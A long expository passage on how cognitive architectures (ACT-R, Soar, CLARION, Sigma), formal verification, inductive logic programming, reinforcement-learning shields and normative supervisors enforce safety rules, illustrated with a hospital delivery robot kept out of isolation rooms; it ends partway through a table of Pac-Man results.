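Soar reaches an impasse when its rules are not enough to choose an operator or carry one out. It then opens a substate, in which it can plan, search its memory or break a large action into smaller ones. When this produces a result, Soar can save it as a new rule through chunking. The rule's conditions are the facts outside the substate that the reasoning depended on, and its action is the result. In similar situations later, the rule produces the result in one step.

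Soar's learned rules can be very general. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, describes an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 and only 8 in version 9.6. Learned rules also take effect quickly. Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that Soar can compress any number of rule firings into a new rule and needs to learn that rule only once, so it avoids the slow start of ACT-R's merged rules.

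Chunking can bypass a prohibition. Suppose the robot selects the operator "deliver to room 12" but has no rule that carries it out. It opens a substate and considers smaller operators, such as "wait" and "enter". The prohibition rules out "enter" for isolation rooms, but room 12 is an ordinary room today, so the robot drives in. Chunking may save this as "if 'deliver to room 12' is selected and the robot is at the door, send the drive command". On later visits the new rule sends the command immediately. No impasse arises and the robot never proposes "enter", so there is no proposal for the prohibition to remove, even if room 12 has since become an isolation room. The manual gives an example of the same form, in which a learned rule sends a movement command to a gripper once the agent has selected "pick up".

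Chunking takes the new rule's conditions from rules that fired, so the new rule includes the safety check only if one of those rules tested it. If the rule that proposes "enter" requires the reading "ordinary room", and that reading is stored outside the substate, the learned rule will require it too. A prohibition that applies only to isolation rooms does not fire while the room is ordinary, so chunking copies no conditions from it. The designer should therefore write the check into the proposal rule as well as the prohibition.

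When a prohibition fires in the substate and leads the robot to choose something else, chunking always includes the prohibition's conditions in the rule it learns. For reject, better and worse preferences, it does so only if the "add-osk" option is on. Soar's *chunk* page gives the default as on in the list of settings but off in the text, and the chapter on chunking also gives it as off.

Learned rules can also be wrong when a decision depended on the absence of a fact. Chunking cannot express the absence of a fact inside a substate. If the robot entered because its notes in the substate contained no isolation warning, the new rule will omit that check. Soar has a filter that discards such rules, but it is off by default because some agents would learn nothing with it on.

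The conditions also omit facts that the agent recalls from long-term memory directly into a substate. If the robot entered after recalling that room 12 was ordinary, the new rule will keep applying even after a nurse corrects the memory. Developers sometimes use this effect deliberately so that an agent that learns from instructions doesn't have to look up the instruction every time.

Random choices could even turn a learned number into a permanent rule. If the robot chose "enter" in the substate because of its numeric value, it might choose differently another time, so a rule that always repeats the choice would be incorrect. According to the chapter on chunking, Soar detects such cases and does not save the rule, but the Soar page on the chunk command lists this filter as not yet enabled. If the command page is right, one exploratory entry could make the robot enter every time. A designer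 would have to test whether the filter works in the installed version.

Chunking is off by default. A designer who wants its speed can turn it on everywhere except in the substates that deal with entering rooms.

### CLARION's two levels

ACT-R and Soar attach learned numbers to rules. CLARION, developed by Ron Sun's research group, instead has two separate levels. The lower level consists of neural networks that learn implicit knowledge, such as a skill that a person cannot put into words, and the upper level holds explicit rules. Both levels can hold the same knowledge, and they can recommend different actions.

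When CLARION chooses an action, its lower-level network estimates the value of each action from a description of the situation. CLARION trains this network with Q-learning, which resembles Soar's update but uses the highest action value in the next situation instead of the value of the action the agent chooses next.

CLARION can also turn what the network has learned into rules, using an algorithm called Rule-Extraction-Refinement. When an action turns out well and no rule yet links it to the current situation, the algorithm adds one with that situation as its condition. It then tracks the rule's success rate, widening the condition if the rate is high and narrowing it or deleting the rule if the rate is low. After a fast delivery, the robot might acquire the rule "if at the door of room 12 with a package, enter". More successes could widen this to "if at any door with a package, enter".

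Extraction helps a designer by turning the network's learned behaviour into a readable rule. But the algorithm measures success by the same incomplete reward, so refinement will not correct the rule. The upper level may then contain both the designer's rule "at an isolation room, wait" and a learned rule for doing the opposite.

CLARION can combine the two levels in different ways, and the method determines whether the designer's rule is binding. One method is to pick a level at random for each decision. If CLARION picks the rules 90 per cent of the time and the network gives entering the highest value, the robot will enter on about 10 per cent of its visits.

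Another method takes a weighted sum of the two levels' recommendations. Suppose the rules give waiting 1 and entering 0, while the network gives waiting 0.2 and entering 0.9. With equal weights, waiting scores 0.6 and entering 0.45. If the network has a weight of 0.7 and the rules 0.3, waiting scores 0.44 and entering 0.63, so the learned values outweigh the designer's rules. As long as both levels use a scale from 0 to 1, a weight above one half for the rules always gives waiting the higher score. Even then, the robot would sometimes enter if it chose between the actions with some randomness.

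The designer's rule is a hard constraint only if the rules decide alone whenever one of the designer's rules matches, the designer's rules take priority over extracted ones, and the setting stays fixed. The setting may not stay fixed, because CLARION has a metacognitive subsystem that monitors the other parts and can change their parameters. In CLARION's account of human psychology, the balance between the levels can also shift. Sun and his colleagues have proposed that anxiety shifts it and that this explains why people perform worse under pressure. A robot's designer would not want a similar shift to weaken the rule about isolation rooms.

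### Sigma's single graph

Rosenbloom designed Sigma to produce many abilities from a small number of general mechanisms. It uses factor graphs, which represent a large function as the product of smaller functions, called factors, that each depend on only a few variables. A rule can be a factor whose values are all 0 or 1, and a learned function can be a factor with values in between, so Sigma can process both with the same calculations.

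For the robot, one factor could hold the learned values, with 0.6 for entering and 0.4 for waiting. A second factor could represent the designer's rule, with 0 for entering an isolation room and 1 for every permitted action. The product for entering an isolation room is then 0.6 × 0 = 0, and it stays 0 however much learning raises the first number.

If the designer uses 0.01 instead of 0, the constraint becomes soft. The product is then 0.006 for entering and 0.4 for waiting, so entering has about 1.5 per cent of the total. If further learning moves the values to 0.99 for entering and 0.01 for waiting, the two products are almost equal.

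In Sigma, a zero rules out an action only if the graph multiplies it by the learned value. When several rules can each propose an action, it makes sense to add their contributions or take the largest, but then a zero from one rule has no effect. The designer also has to keep the factor containing the zero fixed, because Sigma learns by adjusting functions in the graph.

Uncertainty about the room weakens the rule even when its factor is fixed at zero. Suppose the recognition software gives a probability of 0.8 that room 12 is an isolation room and 0.2 that it is ordinary. The graph averages the rule over both possibilities, which gives entering a factor of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With learned values of 0.9 for entering and 0.1 for waiting, the products are 0.18 and 0.1, so entering scores higher. The rule remains a hard constraint when the room is certainly an isolation room, but becomes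 a soft one when that is uncertain. In Soar, the same reading would have to become a definite label before the prohibition could match.

### Where each architecture places its constraints

The table compares the four architectures, using the robot's rule against entering isolation rooms.

| Architecture | Where learned numbers affect the choice | Soft constraint | Hard constraint | How the hard constraint can fail |
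|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Utilities decide between matching rules | A competing rule to wait, or a penalty in the reward | A condition in every rule that can lead into the room | One rule lacks the condition, or a merged rule skips the check |
| Soar | Numeric preferences decide in the last of eight steps | A numeric penalty or a negative reward | A prohibit preference | The prohibition does not match, or a learned rule sends the drive command directly |
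| CLARION | The network's values compete with the rules' recommendations | A weighted sum of both levels, or a random choice between them | The designer's rules decide alone whenever they match | No rule matches, or the metacognitive subsystem changes the setting |
| Sigma | Learned factors multiply with the other factors | A factor between 0 and 1 | A fixed factor of 0 | The room's type is uncertain, or learning changes the factor |

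## What explicit rules let a designer inspect, change and prove

A hard constraint in any of the four architectures works only if the designer finds every rule that could lead to the forbidden action. Advocates of explicit rules expect that designers can do this. They claim people can read the rules, change one without retraining the agent, keep the effects of learning local and prove that the agent will never do certain things. Each claim needs its own test, because one can be true of an agent even if another is false.

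### Reading the rules

A designer who wants to know how the hospital robot could get into room 12 can search its files for every rule that sends a drive command, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. If the robot has 400 rules and 12 of them send that command, the designer only needs to look closely at those 12.

Working out what several rules will do together is much harder. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) gives an example with a planetary lander and two rovers. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which carries them to the lander. The lander can receive samples, pause or transmit data to Earth. Each machine has a plan with two or three states, which makes only 12 combinations. Yet Gordon doubts that most readers could tell from the diagrams whether a rover might deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. A software check of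 all the possibilities showed that this never happens.

Production rules can be even harder to verify. Gordon grants that a set of rules may express a plan more briefly than a diagram of states, but she avoided rules because their interactions make them "very hard to verify". The robot's 400 rules form 79,800 pairs, and any pair could interfere. No one will read through all of these pairs, but a program can, so the main benefit of explicit rules for a large agent is that software can analyse them.

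A designer who sees a learned utility of 9.4 for "wait outside" and 10.3 for "enter" knows that the agent will usually choose "enter". The numbers don't show which trips produced them or whether the reward left something out.

### Changing one rule

Suppose the hospital wants to keep the robot out of rooms that staff are cleaning. The designer can add a condition to the "enter" rule, and it takes effect in the next cycle. With a neural network policy, the developer would normally have to train the policy on new examples and then test whether its other behaviour had changed.

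However, the edit may miss some of what the agent has learned. If ACT-R has already merged the old rule with another through production compilation, the merged rule stays unchanged, and the designer has to find and delete it too.

An edit can also leave existing numbers out of date. Suppose the hospital ends a ban on the service lift. The rule for taking the lift has a utility of 0, but a trip is now worth 14. With ACT-R's default learning rate of 0.2, the utility after n rewarded trips is 14 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), so it takes 11 trips to get within 10 per cent of 14. If a competing rule has a utility of 10 and there is little noise, the robot may hardly ever try the lift. The designer avoids a new training run but may have to reset some numbers by hand.

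### How far learning spreads

In a neural network, many situations share the same weights, so training on one can change the agent's behaviour in others. ACT-R and Soar adjust only the numbers attached to rules that contributed to recent choices. But each number applies wherever its rule matches, so learning affects fewer situations when the rule's conditions are narrower. If the rule for the east corridor does not mention the time of day, fast trips at six in the morning will also lead the robot to use the corridor during visiting hours.

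Because Soar shares an update among several rules, learning in one situation can also change the robot's choices in others. In the earlier example, repeated entries into isolation rooms reduced the designer's penalty but also raised another rule's value for "enter" to about 20.2. If that other rule applies to every room, the robot now overestimates the value of entering ordinary rooms, where the reward is still 14.

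New rules are riskier than new numbers, because they can allow actions that no existing rule would have produced in that situation. Members of the Soar project told Gordon that even a mechanism as simple as chunking can make a system much less predictable.

### What a formal model of ACT-R makes checkable

A proof about an agent needs an exact definition of what the agent can do. Gall and Frühwirth found that ACT-R's implementations contain many technical details that obstruct formal reasoning, so they defined mathematically which steps an ACT-R model can take. They also translated such models into Constraint Handling Rules (CHR), a programming language with established methods of analysis.

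A CHR program works on a collection of facts called constraints. Each rule replaces some constraints with others if a test, called the guard, succeeds. In the translation, every ACT-R buffer becomes a constraint containing the buffer's name, its chunk and the delay before rules can read that chunk. Another constraint lists the stored chunks. A production rule's conditions become the guard of a CHR rule, and the production rule's actions determine the new constraints. Gall and Frühwirth proved that the ACT-R model can move from one state to another exactly when the CHR program can make the corresponding move. An analysis of the program is therefore also valid for the model.

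Their definition leaves out utilities, activation, timing and learning, so any matching rule may fire, and a memory request may return any chunk that fits it. This is an advantage for safety checks because if the robot can never reach a forbidden action when any matching rule may fire, it cannot reach that action under any particular utilities either. A proof of this would still hold after learning that only adjusts numbers.

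The same model would expose the robot's problem with outdated facts, because a request for the type of room 12 may return either the old fact or the new one. The designer would see, without calculating any activations, that a rule relying on memory can lead the robot into the room. However, the proof would apply only to the rules the designer analysed, and each merged rule creates a new program that needs a new proof.

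Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R*, developed one check in full. A model is confluent if it reaches the same result from the same starting point whichever matching rules fire. The test works as follows:

1. It takes two rules and constructs a minimal state in which both match.
2. It applies each rule to that state separately.
3. It checks whether the two resulting states can lead to a common later state.
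4. If they cannot, it names the two rules.

The test repeats this for every pair of rules and every way their conditions can overlap. It excludes states that no ACT-R model could be in. If the model always stops, the test is certain to give an answer.

This test could help find the forgotten rules that make hard constraints in ACT-R fragile. Suppose the designer has added the sign condition to "enter" but overlooked "follow the shortest route". At the door of room 12, "follow the shortest route" and "wait outside" both match. If they lead to different results, the test reports both rules.

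But confluence concerns only the agent's final state, so a test for it can miss violations of safety rules, which often restrict what happens on the way. If both rules end with the robot back in the corridor, the package delivered and the same facts in memory, the model passes the test even though one route went through the isolation room. A robot that works all day also never reaches a final state, so the designer would have to analyse one delivery at a time.

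Gall and Frühwirth do not expect whole models to be confluent, since people have competing strategies for the same task. They suggest further checks, such as whether a certain buffer always ends up with a certain value, and a version that would calculate the probability of a result. Their running example is a child who counts by recalling which number comes next. The method has a sound mathematical basis, but such a small example gives little evidence of how well it would work on a robot's full set of rules.

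### Proofs that survive a change of plan

Gordon studied agents that change their own plans, which is closer to what chunking and production compilation do. Each plan is a finite-state automaton with a fixed number of states, one for each part of the task, and transitions between them. Each transition lists the actions that trigger it, including actions by other agents. The plan specifies which actions are allowed in each state but not how the agent chooses among them.

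The agents learn through an evolutionary algorithm, which makes small changes to a plan and keeps those that improve performance. Before deployment, a model checker verifies the plan by searching through every state the plan can reach. If a property fails, the checker gives a sequence of actions that violates it. Gordon cites a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes, in which model checking found an error that would have made the vibrations worse.

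She considered two kinds of property. An invariance property requires that something never happens, such as a rover delivering while the lander transmits. A response property requires that one event is always eventually followed by another. For example, whenever the hospital robot collects a package, it must eventually hand one over.

After each change to its plan, an agent would normally have to verify the whole plan again while it is working. Gordon proved that some changes make this unnecessary. A plan allows a set of action sequences, and a property holds if every sequence in the set satisfies it. Removing a transition from a plan of any size cannot add sequences. If L(S) is the set before the change and L(S′) the set afterwards, then L(S′) ⊆ L(S), so any property that held before still holds.

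The table applies her results for a single plan to the hospital robot.

| Change to the plan | Example at a patient's door | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition, or some of the actions that trigger it | The robot may no longer leave a package outside | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move an action to another existing transition from the same state, or to one that stays in that state | Waiting used to lead back to the corridor but now keeps the robot at the door | Preserved | Not guaranteed |
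| Add an action to an existing transition | Driving in now also counts as a way to deliver | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Add a new transition | The robot may go from the door to a room it could not reach before | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Moving an action preserves "never" properties because the robot gains no new actions and reaches no new states. But it can break an "eventually" property because the robot may now wait at the door forever.

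A guaranteed property may also be of little use. If learning removed every action the robot could take after collecting a package, no complete sequence would include a collection. The property "every collection is eventually followed by a handover" would then hold even though the robot stood still with the medicine. Gordon notes that the learner must check separately that its plan is not useless.

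The guarantees are weaker when several agents each learn their own plan. An extra action in one plan can create a new transition in the combined plan, so moving actions no longer preserves "never" properties. Only removals remain safe without another check.

For the other changes, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could affect. If the robot adds one action to an existing transition, the test for a "never" property checks only whether that action is forbidden. The test for an "eventually" property also compares the new action with the trigger and the required response. This second test never accepts a change that breaks the property, but it may reject a harmless one.

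To measure the time saved, Gordon generated random plans for three agents, each with up to 45 states, for a maximum of 91,125 combined states. She ran each method 30 times. After an action was added, checking a "never" property from scratch took 0.205 seconds on average, and the targeted test took 0.000002 seconds. For "eventually" properties, checking from scratch took 2,871 seconds, or about 48 minutes, and the targeted test took 0.000006 seconds, which is the basis for her claim of a half-billion-fold speed-up.

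That figure compares two different jobs. The full check listed every violation, more than 12,500 per run on average, and each one started a further search, while the quick test gave only a verdict. In another experiment with plans of the same size, the changes caused no violations, and a full check of "eventually" properties took less than a second. False alarms also made up a third of the quick test's verdicts for plans with 25 states per agent, and half for plans with 45. Gordon replies that a learner can try many other changes in the time that one full check would take.

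Her results explain why some learning in hybrid architectures is safer than other learning. Adjusting utilities in ACT-R or numeric preferences in Soar changes how the agent chooses among allowed actions, so it cannot break a property she proved for every allowed choice. Production compilation and chunking, which add rules, are more like adding a transition, and she found no general guarantee for that. A designer could leave numeric learning on and require a new check before the agent uses any new rule.

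This may not work as quickly for production rules as it did for Gordon's automata. Her method also does not handle time limits or plans with probabilities, and it does not settle how to repair a plan that fails. In a later interview with Luke Muehlhauser, she called her test plans tiny compared with those of real agents. She said she had always found formal methods hard to scale up to complex problems and had come to favour checking systems while they run. Researchers at NASA's Ames centre who took up her work also moved towards run-time checks.

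### When a program learns the rules from examples

An agent could also learn its rules from examples. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes inductive logic programming (ILP) as a set of techniques for doing this. The user supplies positive and negative examples and background knowledge, and the algorithm searches for a logic program that fits them. For the robot, the examples could be safe and unsafe entries, and the background knowledge could include each room's type. The learned rule might be "the robot may enter a room if the room is ordinary and a nurse is present".

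Comparing ILP with deep learning is useful because both learn from data, so any difference in safety comes from the form of what they learn. Six properties matter to this comparison.

**Specification.** An ILP user can put a requirement into the background knowledge, and a strict algorithm will return only programs consistent with it. Developers of neural networks usually add a penalty to the training objective, which is a soft constraint. ILP loses some of this advantage when its examples contain errors, because algorithms that tolerate errors may also tolerate violations. Some requirements are hard to write in logic, such as what a human face looks like or what people value.

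**Robustness.** Renaming the symbols or repeating an example does not normally change what an ILP program means, but changing one example's label from "safe" to "unsafe" can change the whole program. Neural networks often work well despite small random errors in their input, but an attacker can find tiny changes that make them produce the wrong output.

**Control over generalisation.** Every learner needs assumptions to generalise from examples to new cases. In inductive logic programming (ILP), the user can state which concepts a rule may use and how long the rule may be. Neural network developers choose the network's structure but understand less well why training favours one solution over another. ILP users can, however, restrict the rules so tightly that they have practically written the answer themselves.

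A prover can check whether a logic program meets a requirement by adding the requirement's negation to the program and looking for a contradiction. In the worst case, verification takes impractically long for both logic programs and neural networks, but for restricted kinds of logic it is often easy in practice. *CheckINN* (2022), a paper on a verification library, reports that verification methods for neural networks scale poorly to large networks and cover only a narrow kind of safety property.

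**Editing.** A person can correct a logic program by adding or deleting a clause, as long as the result remains consistent, but has no comparable way to find and remove one unwanted belief in a network's weights and be sure nothing else will change.

A person can read each clause of a logic program and, at least for small problems, follow how the learning algorithm found it. This becomes harder when the algorithm invents its own concepts, because they have no familiar names.

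ILP does well on most of these properties, but only where the data are already neat symbols. Neural networks have overtaken it on nearly all tasks, including some in chemistry and biology where it once succeeded. Combining the two is an obvious remedy, but it may give up most of what made ILP attractive. Many combinations replace true and false with degrees of confidence so that a network can learn the rules by small adjustments. The combined system then satisfies a requirement only to a degree, whereas a strict logic program must satisfy it fully. According to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, one such method still needs people to write templates for the rules by hand.

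ACT-R and Soar avoid part of this loss because their rules still either match or do not match. Sigma is more vulnerable to it because it multiplies rules and probabilities. All three lose some of the benefit of explicit rules when a neural network supplies the symbols.

### Cases the author did not foresee

Proving that the robot never enters an isolation room does not prove that it never spreads an infection. It might still carry a contaminated package out to the corridor or lead a visitor to the wrong door. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) took up Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human, and asked how anyone could formalise a notion as rich and informal as "harm". Gordon answered by replacing the law with specific properties that software can test, such as "never delete a user's file". This makes proof possible, but the proof doesn't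 cover harms that are missing from the list.

Learning makes the gap more serious because an agent may find actions that the author never considered. In Gordon's account of a well-meant adaptation from 1991, the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to help when New York's electricity companies could not meet demand. This caused a local overload and cut off AT&T's own power, and the failure spread until it disrupted communications and air travel across the country. A rule against overloading the local grid would have addressed the immediate cause, but its author would have had to foresee the situation.

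Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a neural network may also fail in situations its training data didn't cover, and that its developers may not find the gap. With rules, developers can at least see what the list covers and add to it after an accident. A designer can also reverse the list to permit only named actions in named conditions, so that the robot stops and calls a nurse in an unforeseen case. This is safer when stopping does no harm, but it would be the wrong default for a robot blocking a corridor during a fire.

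### The cost of writing rules

Each new ward, machine or procedure needs more hand-written rules, and the work of writing them is one reason developers turned to learning. An agent that relied on readable rules for every skill would probably be less capable than its competitors, so few people would use it.

But an agent may not need rules for everything. The hospital robot could learn its routes with a neural network and have only a few dozen explicit rules about where it must not go. This greatly reduces the work, and the prohibitions remain easy to read and change. It also weakens the original claim, because the designer can no longer read how the robot works, only what it must not do. Something also has to enforce those prohibitions on the network while the robot runs.

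Learning could also reduce the effort of writing rules. People often find it easier to judge whether an action was safe than to state a general rule. An ILP system could turn such judgements into a draft rule for a person to check and edit before another system uses it. Language models can also draft rules from written instructions. In both cases, someone still has to notice when a plausible rule is wrong.

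### The network behind a readable rule

In the robot, the condition "the sign says 'isolation room'" depends on a neural network that turns camera images into labels. A designer can read the condition and prove that "enter" will not fire when the label is present, without knowing when the network will produce the label. The proof then depends on the network, which has none of the advantages of explicit rules.

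One response is to verify the network as well. *CheckINN* describes the usual approach, which is to try to prove that changing an image by no more than a limit ε will not change the network's answer. Such a proof could show that slightly dimmer light will not change the answer from "isolation room" to "ordinary room". It would not cover a trolley in front of the sign, because that changes the image by far more than ε.

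## Blocking a learner's forbidden actions while it runs

If a neural network plans the hospital robot's routes, a separate component called a shield can check each action before the robot carries it out, and block or replace any that would break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield from a formal rule and proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent will obey the rule during and after learning.

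### From a rule to a shield

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The robot's rule is G ¬inside, where "inside" is true whenever the robot is in an isolation room. A rule can also link several steps. In one of the paper's test problems, a water tank's valve must stay closed for at least three seconds once it is closed. With one step per second, this rule is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

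The method accepts only safety rules, those whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. Gordon's "never" properties qualify, but her "eventually" properties do not, because the robot could still hand over a package later, however long it has kept it.

Next, the designer models the environment. The model can be coarse and does not need probabilities, but it has to include everything that could happen. For the tank, the designer only needs to state that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and that 0 to 1 litre a second flows out.

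Software then combines the rule and the model into a safety game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The game treats the environment as an opponent to cover the worst case.

To solve the game, the software starts with all the states in which the agent has not broken the rule. It removes every state from which the environment can force a violation in the next round. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the agent into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, W. From any of them, the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the environment does (*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, 2022). In state g,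 after observation l, the shield allows action a exactly when the next state, δ(g, l, a), is in W.

The tank's game has 602 states. Its shield keeps the valve closed whenever the tank holds more than 93 of its 100 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which could let in up to 6 litres.

### Why checking only the next step fails

Suppose a corridor ends at the open door of an isolation room. Cells 0 to 5 are in the corridor and cell 6 is inside the room. The robot's speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step, the robot speeds up by one, keeps its speed or slows down by one, and then moves at the new speed. It is now at cell 0 with a speed of 2.

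A simple check would allow any action that leaves the robot in the corridor after the next move. The table shows a learner that moves as fast as this check permits.

| Step | Position and speed before | Fastest action the check allows | Position and speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 0, speed 2 | Speed up | Cell 3, speed 3 |
| 2 | Cell 3, speed 3 | Slow down | Cell 5, speed 2 |
| 3 | Cell 5, speed 2 | None | Cell 6 or beyond, whatever the robot does |

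The robot's mistake was to speed up at step 1, two steps before the violation, because by step 3 the check has no action left to allow.

Solving the game finds this mistake in advance. The first pass removes cell 5 at speed 2, and cells 4 and 5 at speed 3, because from there even slowing down takes the robot into the room. The second pass removes cell 3 at speed 3, because the only move that stays in the corridor leads to cell 5 at speed 2. A third pass removes nothing. In general, a robot at cell p with speed v can still stop in time if

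p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 5

At cell 0, the shield therefore blocks "speed up" but still lets the robot keep its speed or slow down.

So far, nothing in the environment could change the effect of a command. Suppose the floor may have a wet patch, where a command to slow down has no effect for one step. Until the robot has slipped once, the condition becomes p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 5. At cell 2 with a speed of 2, the robot could keep its speed on a dry floor, but now the shield makes it slow down.

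### Listing the allowed actions or correcting the chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses, much as Soar's prohibit preference removes operators before Soar compares their numeric preferences. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It also works with a finished policy that cannot use such a list. To reduce interference, the learner can rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

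Both versions block an action only if the environment model allows some course of events in which that action leads to an unavoidable violation. A coarse model allows more such courses of events, so the shield blocks more actions.

### Experiments with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small problems.

| Problem | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
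| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | Broke rules during training, and with large penalties never reached the highest reward | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Broke rules during training | No violations, but found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Still crashed at the end of training | Never crashed, learned faster |
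| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Similar score | Similar score, no violations |
| Water tank | Found the best policy | Found it much sooner |

Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute. In the grids, the shield speeds up learning because each correction lets the learner update its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the one carried out, up to four at once.

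Blocking actions thus did not lower the reward in any of these tests. The effect on safety is harder to judge because the paper plots reward and does not count the unshielded agents' violations. Both grid shields used an exact model of the environment, so the tests do not show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers only environments that behave as the model allows. If the environment does anything else, the game counts as a win for the agent, so the shield is not built to handle such events. If the wet patch in the corridor lasts for two steps instead of one, the robot may slide into the isolation room even though its shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside but consider it unavoidable, because no one can tell which actions are unsafe without some knowledge of their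 effects.

Like a production rule, the shield needs correct symbols. In *Seaquest*, the learner saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield in a hospital would have no simulator to read from. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that guards for physical systems are difficult to build without relying on machine learning to perceive the surroundings.

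Finally, some safe action must always be available. A shield that starts in the winning region never runs out of safe actions, provided the model is correct. But if staff switch it on when the robot is at cell 5 with a speed of 2, it cannot prevent a violation. Rules can also be so strict that the winning region is empty, in which case no shield exists.

### Proofs about physical motion

A real corridor has no cells. Position and speed vary continuously, so software cannot list every state and remove the bad ones. André Platzer and his colleagues instead prove a formula that covers all positions and speeds at once. They use differential dynamic logic, in which a model can contain both a controller's decisions and the differential equations of motion. A safety claim has the form

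Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

This means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, Safe will hold however many times the controller acts (Ctrl) and the physical system moves (Plant). The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks the proof.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the approach with a train that must stop before a point e. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. Braking is always allowed. If the train is at position x with speed v, it may accelerate only if

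x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The terms after x are the distances the train covers while it accelerates and then while it brakes to a stop. The same formula works for the hospital robot. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second, can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1, and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. It would cover 0.21 metres while accelerating and 0.605 metres while braking, so it may accelerate only if the door is at least 0.815 metres away. The shield still looks ahead, as in the corridor game, but now does so by checking a single inequality.

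On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the robot would need 1.42 metres to stop, and if it relied on the proof it could overshoot the door by about 60 centimetres. A tool called ModelPlex therefore derives two checks from each proof. One tests whether the proof permits the chosen action, and the other compares the observed motion with the model. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the second check allows a proof about the model to count as evidence about the real machine.

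Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined these checks with reinforcement learning. While the motion fits the model, the agent learns freely among the permitted actions. When it does not fit, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to conditions the model covers. In a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, this method kept the performance benefits of learning. However, the guarantee no longer holds once the model fails, and no proof covers the attempt to return.

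A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addressed this problem by giving the agent several models, each with its own proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and it discards a model when the observed motion contradicts it. With one model for a dry floor and one for a wet floor, the robot would at first keep to the 1.42-metre limit. After braking once at the full rate, it could rule out the wet floor and use the 0.815-metre limit. The agent can also choose actions to help eliminate a model. This works only if one of the models is accurate and some action is safe under all the models not yet discarded.

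Feng and colleagues go further and let the agent estimate unknown quantities in a single model, such as the slope of the track. As noisy measurements narrow the bounds on each quantity, the shield permits more actions. Their rules for updating the bounds ensure that an update never changes a state's classification from safe to unsafe. Because the bounds are statistical, the guarantee is probabilistic. It still depends on the designer choosing the right kind of equation and describing the measurement noise correctly.

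Platzer (2024) presents this work in *Intersymbolic AI* as part of a general pattern in which symbolic methods describe a system, a learner finds a good way to control it, and symbolic methods then make the result safe to use. He warns that it is naive to expect the strengths of the two approaches simply to add up and their weaknesses to cancel out.

### Rules with exceptions and conflicts

The rules so far have been absolute, but many human rules have exceptions. A hospital might forbid robots to enter isolation rooms except when they carry emergency equipment. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues handled such exceptions with defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. An obligation holds if an applicable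 rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one.

They tested their supervisor in the video game Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. Pac-Man can only stop or move north, south, east or west, so further rules define which of these actions count as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a scared ghost could be in the cell he enters after the move.

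At each step, the supervisor translates the positions into logical facts, and a theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid. The supervisor removes those actions, and the trained policy picks the best remaining action. Neufeld and colleagues used a "hungry" policy that had learned to chase scared ghosts and a "safe" one that had learned to avoid all ghosts. They ran 100 games in each condition.

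| Policy and rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hungry, eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Safe, eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
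| Hungry, eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger points | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

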